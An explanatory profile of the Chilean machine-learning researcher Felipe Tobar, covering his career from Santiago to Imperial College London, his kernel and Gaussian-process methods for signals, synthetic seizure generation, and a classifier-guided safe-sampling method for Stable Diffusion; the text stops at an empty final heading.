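# Felipe Tobar: career and research of a Chilean machine-learning scientist

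## Who is Felipe Tobar, and how did his career lead from Santiago to London?

Felipe Tobar is a Chilean machine-learning researcher in the Department of Mathematics at Imperial College London. He trained as an electrical engineer in Santiago and received his doctorate from Imperial in 2014. He then spent a year at the University of Cambridge and nine years at Universidad de Chile before returning to Imperial in October 2024.

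His work lies between signal processing and machine learning. Signal processing deals with signals, which are quantities measured over time or space, such as sound, brain activity or a star's brightness. It involves removing noise from them, filling in missing stretches and predicting what comes next. Machine learning is the design of programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. Tobar combines the two largely through kernels, which are functions that measure how similar, or how strongly correlated, two inputs are. With a kernel, a program can estimate an unknown value from the known values at similar inputs.

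Most of the dates in Tobar's career come from Tobar himself, mainly from the CV he keeps on Imperial College London's website. Three universities confirm the main steps. Imperial holds his thesis and announced his appointment in 2024, Cambridge lists him as a former member of its machine-learning group, and Universidad de Chile named him as a director in its job advertisements. The information about his grants and research visits comes from his own pages.

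### From electrical engineering to a doctorate

Tobar studied electrical engineering at Universidad de Chile from 2003 to 2007. He stayed for a master's degree (2008-2010) in control systems, which keep machines and processes behaving as desired. In 2008 he was also an exchange student at the University of British Columbia in Canada. He later wrote in his thesis that two engineers in Santiago, Manuel Duarte and then Marcos Orchard, had encouraged him to go into research.

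The early papers on Tobar's *Publications* page at Imperial College London, written with Orchard, deal with practical problems. A 2009 paper is about forecasting when equipment will fail, a 2011 paper is about detecting anomalies in power plants, and a 2012 paper is about the volatility of financial systems. ANID, Chile's national research agency, also lists a thesis by him on the volatility of financial returns. All of this work involved inferring something hidden from imperfect measurements, and in his doctorate he worked on the same problem in a more general form.

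Tobar moved to Imperial in 2010 on a grant from Becas Chile, the state's scholarship programme for study abroad. Danilo Mandic, a specialist in adaptive signal processing, supervised him in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. Tobar finished his thesis, *Kernel-based adaptive estimation*, in August 2014, and Imperial awarded the degree that November. The thesis is listed in Spiral, Imperial's open repository, under his full surname, Tobar Henriquez.

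### The thesis

Adaptive estimation uses a stream of noisy measurements to estimate a signal's true present value (filtering) or its next value (prediction). The estimator keeps adjusting as data come in because the signal's behaviour may change. Good equations for the process can guide the estimator's design, but often none exist, and the estimator has to learn from the data.

Kernel methods do this with a weighted sum. If x stands for the recent past of the signal, the estimate is

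ŷ(x) = a₁K(s₁, x) + a₂K(s₂, x) + … + aₙK(sₙ, x)

where K is the kernel, s₁ to sₙ are stored examples and a₁ to aₙ are weights that the program learns. A stored example that resembles the present situation counts for more. The sum can follow curved, irregular relationships even though it is linear in the weights. The reason, as Tobar (2014) explains, is that the kernel stands in for a calculation in a much larger space of features, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. In that space a linear rule is enough, and the program never has to compute the coordinates there.

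However, a single kernel has fixed properties, such as its width, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. A width that suits calm wind may suit gusts badly. Tobar's first proposal, high-dimensional kernel learning, replaces the kernel's single real number with several. He worked through three versions, using complex numbers (which have two parts), quaternions (which have four) and vectors of any length. The vector version amounts to running several ordinary kernels side by side, each with its own weights, and combining their estimates. This suits signals with several channels that influence each other, such as the two components of wind speed. Using quaternion kernels with confidence required a proof that the feature spaces behind them exist and behave properly, which Tobar and Mandic published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2014.

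In one of the simpler experiments, Tobar fitted an artificial nonlinear function by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Of the kernel widths he tried, 1.48 gave the lowest training error, 3.11. Training error is measured on data the method has already seen, so it shows how close the fit is but is a poor guide to prediction. He also compared single-kernel and multiple-kernel fits of the function. The wind experiment was a better test of prediction. Tobar took recordings with low, medium and high dynamics, fitted a single-kernel filter to each regime, and compared all three with one multiple-kernel filter across every regime, averaging over 30 trials. He concluded from the experiments that high-dimensional kernels can learn different behaviours in different regions of the data.

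The second proposal deals with noise. Existing kernel filters expressed the current value of a signal as a function of its past values, with noise added at the end. But those past values are themselves noisy measurements. Tobar's kernel-based state-space model separates the two:

Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ) + noise, and Yₜ = a noisy measurement of Xₜ

Here X is the true signal, which nobody observes, Y is what the instrument records, and f is the rule that determines how the signal changes from one moment to the next. Tobar wrote f as a weighted sum of kernels. Both the true signal and the weights are unknown, so the program has to estimate them together, using two sampling techniques. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible weights, drawing the probable ones more often, while a particle filter keeps many guesses about the hidden signal and reweights them with each new measurement. The result is a probability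 distribution, which shows how uncertain the estimates are.

To test whether the model could follow a changing system, Tobar simulated one whose rule f was fixed and stable until step 30, changed between steps 30 and 60, and then stayed fixed in an unstable form. He had the model estimate the rule at steps 30 and 90, before and after the change. He then applied the approach to recordings of where a person looked and to the frequency of Britain's national electricity grid. The approach takes more computation than an ordinary filter because the program must track many samples instead of one estimate.

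### Cambridge, then back to Santiago

In August 2014, the month he finished writing his thesis, Tobar became a research associate in the Machine Learning Group at Cambridge, where he stayed until August 2015. The move was a natural step from the second half of the thesis, which had already used probabilities to describe the unknown rule. He began to publish with Richard Turner and Thang Bui on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. These became his main subject for the next several years.

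Tobar returned to Universidad de Chile in September 2015 as a research fellow at its Center for Mathematical Modeling (CMM). Mathematical engineers from that university and Universidad de Concepción founded CMM in 2000, and it is also a joint laboratory of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. According to its *Mission & Vision* page, CMM aims to create new mathematics and apply it to problems from other sciences, industry and public policy. It pays particular attention to mining, astronomy and energy because Chile's economy has advantages in those areas. The centre offered someone with Tobar's training real data and people who needed it analysed. He co-led its data science unit from 2018 to 2020.

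According to his current CV, he joined the Department of Mathematical Engineering as an assistant professor in October 2018 and held that post until May 2021. On an older CV at Universidad de Chile, he called the post "Adjunct Lecturer" and gave its end date as June 2020. Both CVs have him starting in October 2018 and becoming an associate professor in June 2021.

He also coordinated the university's new Master of Data Science, and his pages again differ on the dates. Both CVs give March 2020 to April 2021, while the short biography on his old Chilean homepage gives 2020 to 2022. Universidad de Chile's *Plenaria N° 614* (2021) shows the proposal to create the degree on the University Senate's agenda for 7 January 2021, and in June the Center for Mathematical Modeling announced that the first applications would open that month. If the CVs are right, Tobar coordinated the degree while four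 departments were setting it up and left before the first students applied. The biography's dates would mean he was still coordinating it when the first students started. The CV dates are the better guess because they are more exact and appear twice, though all three accounts are his own.

In 2021 Tobar and six colleagues also published a paper on teaching data science to engineers. In 2022 he published a book in Spanish on the age of data, *Una Mirada a la Era de los Datos*, with Jocelyn Dunstan and Alejandro Maass.

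### Directing IDIA

The associate professorship was at the Initiative for Data and Artificial Intelligence (IDIA), initially called an institute, which the Faculty of Physical and Mathematical Sciences had approved in October 2020. Martínez, the faculty's dean, and Munizaga, its director of academic affairs and research, made the case for it in *Un Instituto de Datos e Inteligencia Artificial para Chile*. Their economic argument was that industrial production had become so concentrated that countries like Chile could do little except supply raw materials, but the market for goods made from data was young enough to enter. They thought Chile had a head start because of its experience with astronomical data and its national identity number, which makes records unusually easy to link. They added that linking records raises an ethical question about who uses the information and for what.

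The other argument was that researchers working on data were scattered across the departments of computer science, electrical, industrial and mathematical engineering, and several research centres, including CMM. The faculty therefore let academics belong to both IDIA and their own department for the first time. Fifteen academics joined the dean's founding committee, and the faculty opened a competition for three full-time posts.

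Tobar directed IDIA from May 2022 to September 2024. It was still small and new, and much of his job was recruiting. A 2023 advertisement for a tenure-track academic described IDIA as recently established and listed Tobar as the contact. He was also the contact that year for postdoctoral positions funded by NIC Chile, the registry for Chile's .cl internet addresses. In April 2024 IDIA announced the arrival of a new academic, Sebastián Ferrada. Under Tobar, IDIA also held an introductory workshop for pupils at a secondary school and a three-day summer school in December 2023, which drew more than 150 participants according to IDIA's *Noticias* page. Tobar also wrote on policy in these years, including *Inteligencia artificial y datos*, a contribution to the faculty's series on Chile's proposed new constitution.

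While director, he also ran a research group called GAMES, from the Spanish for machine learning, inference and signals. In late 2023 it had eleven members, all students on the Master of Data Science. Four worked on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other data by removing the noise step by step. The other seven worked on varied subjects, including genomics, career choices in science and manatee calls. Earlier members included the doctoral student Gonzalo Ríos and the postdoctoral researcher Elsa Cazelles, who later took a CNRS post at an institute in Toulouse. Tobar was a visitor at the same institute in January and February 2022.

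The public grants Tobar held as principal investigator show how his research interests changed. The first, for 2016-2017, came from a scheme to help Chilean researchers return home and supported work on multivariate adaptive estimation, which continued his thesis. Fondecyt, the state's main fund for research projects, then gave him a grant for 2017-2020 to study the link between Gaussian processes and spectral estimation (working out how a signal's power is spread over frequencies). His next Fondecyt grant, for 2021-2025, was for generative models, which include diffusion models. Google also gave him four awards between 2021 and 2023. Two were for detecting epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, the first of them in newborns. The others were for monitoring manatees and for studying gender equality in engineering education at his own university.

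### Return to Imperial

Tobar left Universidad de Chile in September 2024 and joined Imperial College London the next month, in a post shared between the Department of Mathematics and I-X, the college's interdisciplinary AI initiative. In an interview for the *I-X Meet the Team Series*, he said the mix of backgrounds at I-X attracted him. He named safe sampling as a flagship project, which changes how a trained image model draws its outputs so that it produces less harmful content.

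Imperial appointed Tobar as a Senior Lecturer and announced him under that title. His current web CV lists him as Associate Professor from October 2024, but a fuller version dated 3 December 2024 (Tobar, 2024, *Felipe Tobar CV*) and his CMM biography both list him as Senior Lecturer. He may have used "Associate Professor" to translate the British rank for readers elsewhere, or he may have received the title later and listed it from the start of the job.

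Tobar kept his ties to Chile after the move. The Center for Mathematical Modeling lists him as an International Research Associate in its data science group for 2025-2026. His first doctoral student at Imperial, Camilo Carvajal Reyes, had also been his master's student in Santiago, where Carvajal was already working on safe sampling. Carvajal now studies flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming simple random values, and applies them to time series. According to Tobar's Imperial College London homepage, a second student, Skye Purchase, joined in October 2025 to work on generative models that respect the laws of physics.

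In the 2025-2026 academic year, Tobar taught two master's modules. He taught one, on the mathematics behind machine learning, with Eleonora Giunchiglia. The other was his own ten-week course for the MSc in Applied Mathematics, *Probabilistic Generative Models*, with Carvajal and Purchase as teaching assistants. It began with information theory and the estimation of hidden variables and reached kernels and Gaussian processes in the fourth week. Later weeks covered transformers, the design behind current language models, and the last two covered diffusion models. Students completed two programming assignments and then sat an exam on the theory.

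## How did he use Gaussian processes to study signals?

Most of Tobar's work on signals after his doctorate uses Gaussian processes, which he took up at Cambridge. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For a signal, the inputs are usually times, and the kernel k(t, t′) is now the covariance between the signal's values at times t and t′. Before any measurements, the model allows a wide range of curves, and each measurement narrows the range around it.

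### Predictions and spectra

Suppose an instrument records values y₁ to yₙ at times t₁ to tₙ, and each value is the signal plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the signal averages zero, the prediction for any other time t is Gaussian, with

mean = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(t, t) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

Here y is the list of measurements, K is the table of covariances between every pair of measurement times, c is the list of covariances between t and those times, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the uncertainty before any measurements, minus the amount they remove. The formulas are exact only if the noise is Gaussian, and a few extreme readings can shift the mean a lot. Inverting the table for n measurements takes a number of operations proportional to n³, so ten times the data requires about a thousand times the computation.

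Most of Tobar's models are also stationary, which means that the covariance depends only on the gap τ between two times. In that case the kernel and the power spectral density S(ξ), which gives the signal's power at each frequency ξ, are a Fourier pair, so each determines the other:

S(ξ) = ∫ k(τ) e^(−2πiξτ) dτ and k(τ) = ∫ S(ξ) e^(2πiξτ) dξ

By Bochner's theorem, any non-negative spectrum with finite total power gives a valid kernel. This is useful because drawing a non-negative curve is much easier than checking that a function is a valid covariance. The approach assumes that the signal behaves the same way throughout, which is reasonable for a short stretch of speech but not for a long recording of brain activity.

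Estimating a spectrum from real data is hard because the Fourier transform adds up the signal over all time, so the value at each frequency depends on every moment. Tobar (2018) points out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Spectral Estimation* that uncertainty from gaps and noise therefore spreads across all frequencies. The periodogram, the classical estimate, normally relies on evenly spaced samples. The Lomb-Scargle method fits sine waves by least squares and can handle unevenly spaced samples, but it does not by itself measure the uncertainty in its estimate.

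### Learning the kernel from data (2015)

Researchers usually built a kernel by hand from a few standard shapes, or used a flexible formula such as the spectral mixture kernel, whose spectrum is a sum of Gaussian bumps. The standard shapes are too simple for many sounds, while a formula with many parameters can end up fitting the noise. In 2015 Tobar, Bui and Turner, in *Learning Stationary Time Series using Gaussian Processes with Nonparametric Kernels*, put a probability distribution on the kernel itself. They modelled the signal as

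f(t) = ∫ h(t − s) x(s) ds

where x is white noise, which has equal power at every frequency, and h is a filter that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. They drew the filter from a Gaussian process. For any one filter the signal is also a Gaussian process, and its spectrum is the squared size of the filter's Fourier transform. Learning about the filter therefore means learning about the spectrum and the kernel too. Nobody observes the filter or the white noise, and the model multiplies them together, so there is no exact solution. The authors used a variational approximation, which finds the member of a simpler family of distributions that comes closest to the true one.

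They first tried it on 880 noisy samples from a process with a known, simple kernel, and recovered the kernel to within about 5%. When the kernel was more complicated, the discrepancy was 18.6% for the kernel and 15.8% for the spectrum, so they were rather generous to call that result "remarkably accurate". The test on speech was more convincing. Using 20% of 1,750 audio samples, irregularly spaced, the model found the main peaks of the spectrum and their widths. The spectral mixture kernel found the four main peaks with ten components but not with four.

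In the reviews of the paper that NIPS published, one reviewer noted that the spectral mixture kernel had done better on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The authors agreed, saying that their method had smoothed the spectrum slightly too much. Another reviewer objected that they had ignored system identification, the branch of control engineering in which engineers have long estimated filters from data. The authors promised more comparisons, and the final version includes comparisons with the periodogram and two other established spectral methods.

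### Several channels at once (2017)

Many recordings have several channels, such as readings from neighbouring weather stations. If one station fails, a model that describes how the channels are related can use the others to help fill the gap. One channel may lag behind another, or its waves may be at a different point in their cycle. In *Spectral Mixture Kernels for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Parra and Tobar (2017) designed a kernel that allows for both.

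They relied on Cramér's theorem, the multi-channel version of Bochner's. At each frequency, the spectra of the channels and the cross-spectra between them form a matrix, and the kernel is valid if no combination of channels has negative power. Parra and Tobar gave each channel i a complex-valued function Rᵢ and defined the cross-spectrum of channels i and j as the conjugate of Rᵢ times Rⱼ. The power of any combination is then a square, so the condition always holds. With Gaussian bumps for the functions, the covariance between two channels has the form

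kᵢⱼ(τ) = α exp(−½v(τ + θ)²) cos(μ(τ + θ) + φ)

where θ is the delay, φ the phase difference, μ the frequency, v the rate at which the correlation fades and α the strength. Each pair of channels has its own values, and the full kernel adds up several such terms.

The main test used an artificial signal, its derivative and a delayed copy. The model was given the signal over the whole period but the other two only in the first half, and had to estimate the rest. On the delayed copy its mean absolute error was 0.146, against 0.368 for the next best method. The gains on real data were much smaller. When the authors removed half of the temperature readings from one of four weather stations in southern England, their kernel was significantly better at only one station. It also gave the best estimates of cadmium in Swiss soil, but the simplest of the multi-channel models did better on copper. The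 four temperature records were very similar, and a kernel that can represent delays helps most when the data contain them.

### A posterior over the spectrum (2018)

The 2015 model gave only an approximate posterior for the spectrum. In 2018 Tobar obtained an exact posterior for a slightly different quantity, the spectrum of the particular signal underlying the data rather than the spectrum of the process that generates such signals.

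1. Put a Gaussian process prior with a stationary kernel on the signal f. With Gaussian noise, the measurements are jointly Gaussian with the signal.
2. Look at the signal through a window. A curve from a stationary process goes on for ever without dying away, so its Fourier transform does not exist. Tobar multiplied the signal by e^(−αt²), which fades to zero on both sides, and defined the local spectrum as F(ξ) = ∫ f(t) e^(−αt²) e^(−2πiξt) dt.
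3. Notice that this integral is linear. It is in effect a weighted sum of the signal's values, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian. F(ξ) is therefore jointly Gaussian with the measurements.
4. Use the kernel to work out the covariance between F(ξ) and each measurement, and put these covariances in place of c in the prediction formulas. With the prior variance of F(ξ) in place of k(t, t), the formulas now give the mean and variance of the spectrum at frequency ξ instead of the signal at time t.
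5. Square the real and imaginary parts of F(ξ) and add them to get the power. The expected power is the sum of their squared means and their variances.

The result is the same as taking the Fourier transform of every curve that could have produced the data and averaging the transforms, weighted by each curve's probability. It is exact for a given kernel, so the error bars don't include uncertainty about the kernel itself.

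Tobar trained the method on one heart-rate signal and then gave it an unevenly spaced 10% of the samples from another. Its range of plausible spectra included the one that Lomb-Scargle produced from the complete, noise-free signal. He also looked for the roughly 11-year cycle in sunspot numbers, and the estimated spectrum had its highest peak at about 0.089 cycles a year, or one every 11.2 years. He could not get the spectral mixture kernel to train properly on the same data, and suspected this was because sunspots are neither strictly periodic nor Gaussian. His own method also assumes a Gaussian signal, but he avoided the training step by setting its parameters by hand, with a broad prior over frequencies.

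### The sinc kernel and the Nyquist rate (2019)

Gaussian bumps never reach zero, so they are a poor description of a signal, such as filtered audio, that has no power outside some band of frequencies. In *Band-Limited Gaussian Processes*, Tobar (2019) replaced the bumps with rectangles. If the spectrum is flat over a band of width Δ centred on zero, the kernel is a scaled sinc function, σ² sin(πΔτ)/(πΔτ), where σ² is now the variance of the signal. For a band centred on another frequency ξ₀ (and its mirror image at −ξ₀), the kernel has an extra factor of cos(2πξ₀τ).

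For example, take a signal with variance 1 and a spectrum that is flat from −1 to 1 Hz. The bandwidth is 2 Hz and the kernel is

k(τ) = sin(2πτ)/(2πτ)

Suppose that a single noise-free measurement at time 0 gives the value 2. The prediction formulas then reduce to a mean of 2k(t) and a variance of 1 − k(t)². At 0.25 seconds the kernel equals 0.637, so the prediction has mean 1.27 and variance 0.59. At 0.5 seconds the kernel is zero, so the measurement gives no information about the signal at that time, and the prediction has the same mean of 0 and variance of 1 as before the measurement.

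Half a second is also the longest sampling interval that the Nyquist-Shannon theorem allows for this signal. Under the theorem, evenly spaced samples can perfectly reconstruct a band-limited signal if there are at least twice as many per second as its highest frequency in hertz. The highest frequency here is 1 Hz, so the signal needs two samples a second. At that spacing the kernel is zero between any two samples, so no sample repeats information from another and the table K is easy to invert. Adding a second measurement, at 0.5 seconds, lowers the variance at 0.25 seconds from 0.59 to 0.19, and two more, at −0.5 and 1 second, lower it to 0.10. Tobar proved that with an endless series of noise-free samples the variance falls to zero and the mean becomes the classical formula for reconstructing the signal.

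He then tested the kernel on speech with all frequencies above 750 Hz filtered out, using 200 of 1,000 samples with added noise. The reconstruction added no unwanted frequencies, while the spectral mixture kernel and a cubic spline both did. The original recording had 16,000 samples a second, and a fifth of that rate is still about twice the Nyquist rate, so the test was easier than the fraction suggests. One can also use the Nyquist rate to decide how far to compress a dataset. For a heart-rate signal with 600 observations, Tobar needed only 54 inducing points, a small set of values that stand in for the full data.

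The sinc kernel's rectangles later helped to fix a fault in the 2017 kernel. In *The Minecraft Kernel*, Simpson, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2021) showed that the 2017 kernel cannot represent two strongly correlated channels unless their spectra have the same shape. The fault arises where bumps in the spectra overlap. Suppose that at some frequency two bumps contribute power of 9 and 1 in one channel, and 1 and 9 in the other. The 2017 kernel pairs the first bump with the first and the second with the second, so the highest correlation it allows is (√9 + √9)/10, or 0.6, when the true correlation could be 1. Adding more bumps makes this worse because it creates more overlaps. Rectangles can sit side by side without overlapping, and Simpson and colleagues proved that a multi-channel version of the sinc kernel can approximate any stationary multi-channel kernel as closely as desired. They credit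 the single-channel sinc kernel to a 1967 paper by Yao as well as to Tobar.

### Cheaper training (2026)

The cubic computing time matters most in training, when the program searches for the kernel parameters that make the data most probable. Each step of the search requires inverting the n × n table and computing its determinant again. Researchers usually summarise the data with m inducing points, which reduces each step to about nm² operations, but the program must also find good positions for the points, and the estimate of the noise can be biased. In December 2025 Tobar gave an invited talk on alternatives to standard training, according to his Imperial College London homepage, and two papers followed in January.

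Ehrhardt and Tobar (2026), in *Accelerated training of Gaussian processes using banded square exponential covariances*, start from the fact that distant observations are often almost uncorrelated. With the square exponential kernel, s² exp(−τ²/2ℓ²), the covariance falls to nearly zero once the gap τ is a few times the length-scale ℓ. They keep each observation's covariance with its b nearest neighbours on either side and set the rest to zero. A step then costs about nb². The danger is that a table with entries removed may no longer be a valid covariance, so they derived a bandwidth that is safe:

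b = √(3/2 + (2ℓ²/δ²) ln(2s²ℓ²/(3σ²δ²))), rounded up

where δ is the smallest gap between observations and σ² is again the noise variance. (If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, b is 2.) In one of their tests, with 2,000 samples, this gave a bandwidth of just 19. The number of observations does not appear in the formula, so a longer recording at the same spacing needs no wider band.

On 3,315 monthly sunspot numbers and 4,000 samples of newborn brain activity, the banded method was almost exactly as accurate as the full Gaussian process and much faster, though the paper shows the times only in plots. The method works only for one-dimensional signals and this one kernel. The bandwidth also stays fixed while the parameters change during training, so a band that is wide enough for the final values may be too narrow for earlier ones.

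Kassi, Stankewitz and Szabó (2026), an independent group, have since worked out when this kind of shortcut is safe. In *Posterior contraction rates for banded approximations of Gaussian processes*, they developed a similar method for more kernels and noted that Ehrhardt and Tobar had given no statistical guarantees. In an experiment with 10,000 observations and the square exponential kernel, 225 neighbours were too few to give a valid result, 270 gave a valid but inaccurate one, and 400 came very close to the exact answer. With the roughest kernel they tried, even 9,500 neighbours were not enough, so banding saved practically nothing. They also found that the number of neighbours has to grow with the number of observations. This does not contradict Ehrhardt and Tobar, who add observations by making the recording longer, whereas Kassi and colleagues pack more observations into the same region.

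*Efficient Gaussian process learning via subspace projections* (Cazelles and Tobar, 2026), the other January paper, compresses the data instead. It replaces the n measurements with p random weighted sums of them, where p is much smaller than n. These sums are also jointly Gaussian, so the program can find the kernel parameters that make them most probable. Each step takes about pn² operations, which is more than with inducing points, but the search needs fewer steps. The table gives the results for 3,319 sunspot numbers with four kernels, 100 inducing points and 100 projections. The first figure in each cell is the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

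| Kernel | Exact training | Inducing points | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square exponential | 1,549 in 197 s | 1,692 in 7 s | 1,585 in 20 s |
| Laplace | 1,433 in 172 s | 1,944 in 69 s | 1,675 in 31 s |
| Rational quadratic | 1,532 in 212 s | 1,765 in 24 s | 1,589 in 42 s |
| Locally periodic | 1,510 in 232 s | 1,770 in 37 s | 1,547 in 31 s |

Projections gave a better fit than inducing points every time but were faster only twice. The pattern was the same with 8,000 samples of newborn brain activity. With the square exponential kernel, for instance, the prediction error fell from 0.303 to 0.194 but training took 306 seconds instead of 148. The method is therefore a good choice when accuracy matters and the dataset is moderately large. With much more data, the n² in its computational complexity would noticeably slow it down.

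### Generating seizures

Programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEG, the recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp, need many labelled examples, but seizures are rare. *Synthesizing Epileptic Seizures* (Moutonnet, Corneck et al., 2026), which Tobar co-wrote with his former supervisor Danilo Mandic and others, uses Gaussian processes to generate artificial seizure recordings. The signal changes character as a seizure develops, so a single stationary model is not enough. The researchers compressed each patient's 18 channels into a few underlying signals, cut these into roughly stationary stretches, and fitted a Gaussian process to each. They then grouped the fitted kernels into 50 types and estimated how often one type follows another and when the changes occur. To make a new seizure, the program draws a sequence of types, generates a signal for each, and converts the result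 back to 18 channels. Finally, a neural network adjusts the waveforms to look more like real EEG.

The authors compared their method with three neural-network generators, using one dataset from children and one from adults. Their synthetic seizures came closest to real ones on seven of eight statistical measures. The authors also trained a seizure detector and tested it on real recordings from patients it had not seen. Adding their synthetic seizures to the real training data raised the detector's F1 score, which combines how many seizures it finds with how many of its alarms are correct, by 5.11 points for the adults and 2.75 for the children. Adding seizures from any of the three neural-network generators lowered the score.

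However, when synthetic seizures replaced the real ones in training, the F1 score fell by 3.05 points for the adults and 9.79 for the children. With the rival methods, the score fell by about 70 points, apparently because the detector had learned to tell real recordings from artificial ones. Moutonnet and colleagues present the method as a way to generate long recordings, but they trained and compared the generators on four-second segments. Some of the children's seizure recordings last more than ten minutes, so the scores are weak evidence that the method can reproduce a whole seizure.

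## What has he done on safer image generation and on applied problems?

A large part of Tobar's work is now generating artificial data, as Moutonnet and colleagues did with seizures. For images, his group uses diffusion models, the type behind the widely used public image generator Stable Diffusion.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts with real images. The program mixes each image with random noise, adding anything from a trace to an amount that hides the picture completely. If x₀ is the original image, the noisy version at step t is

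xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives. It is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to estimate the noise.

To make a new image, the program works backwards:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise ε̂ in the current image xₜ.
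3. Remove that noise to predict the finished image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂)/√ᾱₜ.
4. Add back slightly less noise than before, which gives xₜ₋₁, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.64, so the image has a weight of 0.8 and the noise 0.6. If a pixel has the value 1 and the network estimates the noise there at 0.5, the predicted pixel is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8, or 0.875. The first predictions are vague because almost any picture could be hidden by so much noise, and they get sharper as the noise falls.

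The network also receives the user's text prompt, so the words influence the picture. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result into pixels.

The estimated noise, multiplied by −1/√(1 − ᾱₜ), approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. This gradient, called the score, points in the direction that makes the image more probable. Researchers can steer a diffusion model by adding other gradients to the score.

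### Why Tobar took up safe sampling

In his interview with Imperial College London, Tobar said that people can trick diffusion models into producing violent or discriminatory images, and that harmful use can also be unintentional. Unintentional harm matters to him because anyone can use the tools, including children. He said he wanted to make the internet and AI tools safer for families. He expected difficulties with the mathematics of sampling, the data and computing power needed for training, and testing the models in public settings. He also saw an ethical problem in using and producing violent images for training.

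The method he published the next year needs no new training, and so no collection of violent pictures to train on. In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* ("SFW" stands for "safe for work"), Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) aimed to change only how an already trained model generates images. They considered two simpler options, blocking suspicious prompts and filtering the images afterwards, but objected that both need specialised classifiers and leave in place a model that can still make unsafe images.

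Other researchers had altered the model itself. ESD, the method used for comparison in the paper's tests, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to erase a concept such as nudity. It relies on what the model has learned to associate with the concept's name, so a visual feature that the model has not connected with that word may survive. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues wanted to use a separate classifier instead. An independent body could then supply its own classifier and act as a kind of regulator, as long as the program can compute the classifier's gradients.

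Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) had already used a separate evaluator to steer image generation. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, they had a person label a small number of generated images as acceptable or not, and trained a small model on the labels to guide the sampling. With 30 bad examples and about three minutes of labelling, they reduced the share of church pictures with stock-photo watermarks from 11.4% to 0.76%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues don't need such labels because they describe the unwanted content in words.

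### The safe-sampling method

The outside judge is CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It turns an image or a text into a vector, and vectors for matching images and texts point in similar directions. To score an image x for an unwanted concept c, such as "violence and nudity", the program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors eₓ and e_c:

p_h(x) = (eₓ · e_c)/(‖eₓ‖ ‖e_c‖)

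The score p_h measures similarity, though the paper treats it as an unnormalised probability density of harmful images. A score of 0.23 therefore does not mean a 23% chance that the image is harmful.

At every step of the sampling, the program predicts the finished image x̂₀, decodes it and scores it. It then replaces the prediction with x̃₀:

x̃₀ = x̂₀ − γ ∇log p_h(x̂₀) if p_h(x̂₀) ≥ η

x̃₀ = x̂₀ if p_h(x̂₀) < η

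The gradient ∇log p_h(x̂₀) is the direction in which the harm score rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the score. The strength γ sets the size of the shift, and η is the threshold below which the program does not shift the image. The authors set γ to 75 and η to 0.23 after looking at sample images. The program then adds noise to x̃₀ as usual and moves on to the next step.

The threshold is needed because CLIP's scores can be unreliable, especially for images unlike its training images. Without it, the program would keep altering harmless images because of meaningless differences in their scores. A correction can also make an image look less realistic. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting the predicted finished image instead of the noisy one, which also uses less graphics memory. An earlier theorem implies that the next image will then probably stay close to realistic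 ones. But the theorem assumes that compressing and decoding an image loses nothing and that realistic images form a linear subspace. Neither is exactly true of Stable Diffusion, so image quality has to be tested.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion

The authors tested three versions of the sampler. One used the single concept "violence and nudity", another used the concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, and the multi-concept version used "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "harmful". They generated about 16,000 images per setting from prompts that an existing dataset marks as likely to produce sexual, violent or harassing content. They checked the images for nudity with a separate program, NudeNet, and for inappropriate content more broadly with a classifier called Q16. They also used 500 harmless prompts to measure any damage to ordinary pictures.

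| | Stable Diffusion | ESD | Single concept | Filter concepts | Multi-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detected | 15.9% | 4.0% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Flagged by Q16 | 30.8% | 26.3% | 26.6% | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Harmless prompts: change in match to prompt | – | −0.008 | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Harmless prompts: change in aesthetic score | – | −0.135 | −0.007 | −0.128 | −0.075 |

The multi-concept version cut detected nudity by two thirds, to 5.3%. The authors call this the lowest rate of all the models they tested, but their table gives 4.0% for ESD. On the sexual prompts alone, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 24.7% to 10.3%.

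The results on Q16 are weaker for every method. ESD did best, lowering the rate by less than five percentage points, and the single-concept version came very close. The version with the filter's concepts did worse than no correction. The authors think this may be partly because those concepts cover only sexual content and because the correction lowered the quality of some images, making them more disturbing. Q16 is also built on CLIP, though on a different CLIP model from the one that steers the images, so the two may miss some of the same things.

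On harmless prompts, the multi-concept version lowered Stable Diffusion's average aesthetic score only slightly, by 0.075 from 5.076. The comparison with ESD is rougher because the authors ran it with different software and could not start it from the same noise. On 30 prompts written to produce unsafe images, the multi-concept version lowered the average score by 0.79 from 5.342, but aesthetic quality matters less for those images. The paper gives no detection rates for these prompts, so it is hard to tell how well the sampler would work against someone deliberately trying to get around it.

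### Limits and later work

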